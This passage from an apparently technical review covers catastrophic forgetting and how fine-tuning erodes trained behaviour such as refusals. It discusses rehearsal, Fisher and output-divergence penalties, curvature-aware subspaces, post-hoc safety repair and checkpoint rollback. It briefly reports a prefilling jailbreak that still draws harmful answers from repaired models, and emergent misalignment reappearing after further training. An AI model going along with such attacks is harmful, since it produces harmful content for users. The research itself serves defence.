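At the start of a new task, the gradient of the old loss is almost zero, so rehearsal barely changes the first steps. It corrects the drift only once the model has begun to forget. Later, as the model learns the new task, the gradient of the new loss shrinks and performance on the old task can recover.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, called this temporary drop the stability gap. They found it on seven benchmarks, both with rehearsal and with penalties on changes to the outputs or parameters. The drop was larger when successive tasks were less alike. Most researchers had tested their models only at the end of each task, when much of the lost accuracy had returned.

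Keeping all the old data does not prevent drops in performance on earlier tasks. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn, using the complete data from every task so far, and accuracy on the first task still fell severely at each switch. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites similar drops when language models continue pretraining, and even when the new data comes from the same distribution as the old.

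*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the gap in four reinforcement-learning algorithms. The agents learned to balance a pole in three tasks that differed only in how the agent's measurements were scrambled. With every algorithm, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one task switch, even though the agents kept practising those tasks.

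Pusch and colleagues also tested networks along the straight line between the parameters before and after training on a new task. For two of the four algorithms, these networks performed the first task almost as well as the networks at either end. Performance on the first task had dipped during training, so training took a different path even though the straight line would have largely preserved performance.

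The optimizer can make the gap much larger. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports final accuracy of about 98% with every optimizer on split digits with 1,000 stored images, but the average of each task's lowest accuracy during training was 94.3% with plain SGD and 48.5% with Adam. Resetting Adam raised that average to 81.8%. Adam probably does worse because its average of squared gradients is tiny at the end of a task, which makes its first steps on the next task very large. The paper's own optimizer reached 95.1%.

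A language-model fine-tuning run may last only a few hundred steps, so it could end before the old behavior has recovered.

### Does projection close the gap?

Hess and colleagues expected projection to help because it is meant to block steps that raise the old loss. They preregistered their experiments and applied the projection rules of A-GEM and GEM to the combined gradient of the new and rehearsed data. They stored 100 images per class in one set of runs and all the old data in another. Each cell in the table gives the lowest accuracy on old tasks during training, averaged over tasks, followed by the final average accuracy.

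| Benchmark | Rehearsal | With A-GEM's rule | With GEM's rule | All old data | With A-GEM's rule | With GEM's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated digits | 83.1 / 91.9 | 82.5 / 91.8 | 84.1 / 93.7 | 86.7 / 97.5 | 86.6 / 97.5 | 87.5 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100, same labels in every task | 33.2 / 48.6 | 34.0 / 48.6 | 7.2 / 23.9 | 42.9 / 52.4 | 42.7 / 52.0 | 42.2 / 52.6 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes in every task | 12.4 / 22.8 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 7.1 | 22.5 / 32.2 | 23.1 / 32.5 | 2.8 / 16.5 |
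| miniImageNet, new classes in every task | 8.6 / 16.9 | 8.3 / 16.9 | 0.0 / 4.7 | 16.5 / 28.1 | 16.4 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 3.3 |

Adding A-GEM's rule to rehearsal made no real difference, and adding it to dark experience replay brought no consistent benefit. Adding GEM's rule to rehearsal helped slightly on the digits but often made training on photographs collapse. Rehearsal took 59 seconds alone, 62 with A-GEM's rule and 252 with GEM's.

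A-GEM's rule has little effect because rehearsal has already removed most conflicts. With one old task, the combined gradient is ½(g + p), where g comes from the new data and p from the stored data. The combined gradient conflicts with p only if g's component opposite to p is longer than p. In one set of single-pass runs on CIFAR-100, this never happened.

The experiment tests only projection against loss gradients, which carry little information at the start of a task, when the gap appears. Projecting against output gradients or protecting the layer inputs would restrict those first steps. Hess and colleagues tested neither method, so the theoretical case for combining them with rehearsal remains open.

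A related combination has worked better. *Layerwise Proximal Replay* (Yoo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines rehearsal with an optimizer that limits how much each update changes the network's predictions on past data. Rehearsal methods consistently performed better with this optimizer than with SGD, but the optimizer performed very poorly without rehearsal.

### Charging for movement in sensitive directions

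Elastic weight consolidation stores no examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving away from the old parameters θ*:

training loss + ½λ(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*)

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the formula in Bayesian terms. The old training gives a probability distribution over parameters, which the method approximates with a bell curve centered on θ*. The Fisher matrix F sets how narrow the curve is in each direction.

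The gradient of the elastic weight consolidation penalty is λFD, where F is the Fisher matrix and D is the total displacement. Near a well-fitted solution, this is approximately λ times H₀D, the term that makes a frozen projection fail, so the penalty can resist the cross terms between steps that a frozen loss gradient misses. But F is also frozen, and on the parabola the penalty doesn't resist movement along x, so the run drifts exactly as far as it did with a frozen direction.

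A full Fisher matrix is too large to store, so developers usually keep only its diagonal. Suppose the protected output is the sum of two parameters. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, but a penalty based on the diagonal is as large for this change as for raising both by 0.1, which changes the output by 0.2. The penalty therefore restricts harmless changes and is too small for harmful ones.

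Batra and colleagues tested the Fisher prediction on LLaMA-3-8B across 30 tasks. The predicted loss of alignment matched the actual loss with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the diagonal approximated the full matrix with an R² of 0.887. Such a close fit would make the penalty easy to calibrate, but the similar score that Springer and colleagues used was less reliable.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the part of a LoRA update that lies in the most sensitive directions. The full method, which adds further penalties, reduced alignment drift by up to 50%. However, the sensitive directions are the top directions of a Fisher matrix defined using the gradient of the task loss, so they may not be the ones that refusals depend on. The paper does report that small movements along them reduced refusal accuracy.

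### Charging for changes in the outputs

A penalty on the divergence between the new and original outputs avoids the problem of an outdated matrix, because the program measures the divergence again at each step. It penalizes any change in the sampled outputs, whether curvature, Adam or weight decay caused it. The penalty requires an extra forward pass through the original model, or storage for its outputs.

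The choice of prompts matters a great deal. The version of Learning without Forgetting that Alssum and colleagues tested keeps the model's last hidden states close to those of the original model on the customer's own data. This requires no stored safety examples, but for the tutor it would preserve behavior on mathematics problems and do little to constrain responses to harmful requests.

The penalty can also block wanted changes, as it did in the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier. Its protection also may not last. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) discusses models that behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A divergence penalty suppresses this effect, but according to work the paper cites, a small amount of further training without the penalty can bring the effect back.

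### Choosing directions by curvature

Curvature can also guide the choice of direction before a step raises the old loss. Suppose B is the Hessian of the old loss at its minimum and g is the gradient of the new task's loss. Among all steps that raise the old loss by the same small amount, the one that makes the most progress on the new task points along −B⁻¹g. Multiplying by B⁻¹ shrinks the gradient in directions where the old loss is sensitive, but doesn't remove it.

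For example, let the old loss have curvatures of 100 and 1 along two parameters, and let the training loss have gradient g = (1, 1). An ordinary gradient step of (−0.01, −0.01) lowers the training loss by 0.02 and raises the old loss by about 0.005. The step (−0.0002, −0.0198) lowers the training loss by the same amount but raises the old loss by only about 0.0002.

*CGaLore* (Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, 2026) applies this idea to adapting a speech-recognition model with 367 million parameters. The method approximates the old curvature layer by layer and uses it to filter the new gradient. Every 200 steps, it finds the main directions of the filtered gradient and restricts further updates to the space they span. AdamW runs inside this space, so its rescaling cannot move an update outside it.

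They trained the model on Dutch from the Netherlands and then on Dutch from Belgium, and measured how well it still understood English, German and Spanish. GaLore is the same method without the curvature filter. The post-hoc correction applies the curvature filter to the total weight change after each task. Backward transfer is in percentage points, and lower word error rates are better.

| Method | Backward transfer | Average word error rate |
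| --- | --- | --- |
| GaLore | −17.2 | 28.9% |
| CGaLore | −2.7 | 17.7% |
| GaLore with post-hoc correction | −2.3 | 17.7% |
| CGaLore with post-hoc correction | −1.1 | 16.9% |

In a similar experiment with accented English, the filter improved backward transfer from −4.7 to −0.3 and added only 0.4% to the training time. Correcting the weights after training worked almost as well as filtering during training, which suggests that much of the damage came from changes in directions the new tasks did not need.

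Language coverage mattered more than the amount of data. Cutting the old speech used to measure curvature from 28 hours per language to 8 minutes made little difference. After the first Dutch task, errors on German rose by 135% without the filter, by 41% with curvature measured on English alone, and by 16% with curvature measured on all three languages. Errors on Swedish, which was never in the sample, also rose less, by 24% instead of 52%.

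When no old data is available, the directions to protect have to come from the model itself. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) looks for groups of neurons with nearly identical weights, on the theory that this repetition reflects the main features of the original training data. It trains only some of these redundant neurons and keeps their updates away from the repeated directions. A rare behavior such as refusing may leave too little repetition for PLATE to find.

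Cosentino also proves a limit on approximate protection. Suppose that, to first order, a step of length one in the allowed space can change the old outputs by up to ε. Under a condition on the curvature, some displacement of small length ρ then raises the old loss by at least a constant times ε²ρ². An upper bound has the same form, so halving ε cuts it to a quarter. The lower bound describes the worst direction in the space, which training may not follow.

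### Repairing the model afterwards

Developers can also let the behavior degrade and restore it after fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) raises the model's loss on harmful responses while limiting the rise in its loss on the new task to about 0.1. The method multiplies the gradient on the harmful responses by an approximate inverse Hessian of the new task's loss. The curvature protects the new skill from the safety repair, the reverse of its role in CGaLore.

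They first fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 general instructions. The table shows what percentage of 382 harmful requests received a harmful response.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 |

The repair also raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.2% to 75.1%, close to its original 76.4%. But when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the repaired Llama-3.1 still gave a harmful response 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% originally.

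Bach and colleagues argue that they succeeded because fine-tuning leaves the structure of safety largely intact. Losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.85 to 0.995. These correlations show that the ranking of the examples by loss hardly changed, but the models still lost many of their refusals. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that safety occupies a separate region, and the weight-subspace experiments described earlier suggest that it does not.

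### Measuring and rolling back

Every correction so far targets a particular source of error. Developers can also guard against damage from any cause by testing the behavior at intervals and returning to the last good checkpoint when it has degraded, though this only works if the test detects the damage. They might then continue from that checkpoint with a smaller learning rate, fresh directions or more rehearsal.

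Classical optimization has automatic versions of this check. Blauth and Leithäuser repeatedly halve a step if it breaks a new constraint, and in their simulations the method kept the grid's quality above a chosen level throughout. Goyens and Feppon combine the objective and the constraint error into one score and shrink each step until the score falls by enough. They prove that the method converges even when the functions' curvature isn't known in advance.

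A refusal test is noisier than a geometric constraint. If a model gives harmful responses to 3% of requests, a test with 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it can't reliably distinguish 3% from 4%. Small losses can accumulate unnoticed unless developers compare each checkpoint with the original model rather than the previous checkpoint. Choosing among many checkpoints by the same test also favors those that scored well by chance, so the final model needs to be tested on a separate set of prompts.

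The stability gap, a temporary drop in performance followed by recovery, makes it harder to decide when to test. Hess and colleagues tested their models after every training step, which would take far too much compute for a large language model. Developers can miss the drop if they test rarely, but if they test often, they may roll back a run that was about to recover.

### Which correction addresses which error

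The table covers the four sources of drift. "Limits" means that the error can still occur but meets a force that opposes it.

| Correction | Finite steps | Stale directions | Optimizer distortion | Poor coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring step | Removes most of the error | Corrects the resulting error | Corrects it if applied after the optimizer | No help |
| Rehearsal | Limits | Avoids, by using fresh gradients | Limits | Helps only if the stored examples are varied |
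| Fisher penalty | Limits | The matrix itself goes stale | Limits | No help |
| Output-divergence penalty | Limits | Avoids, by measuring current outputs | Limits | Depends on the prompts |
| Curvature-aware subspace | Reduces | Helps if remeasured | Avoids if the optimizer works inside the subspace | Some benefit beyond the sample |
| Repair after training | Repairs the damage | Repairs the damage | Repairs the damage | Depends on the harmful examples |
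| Measuring and rolling back | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects only what the test prompts cover |
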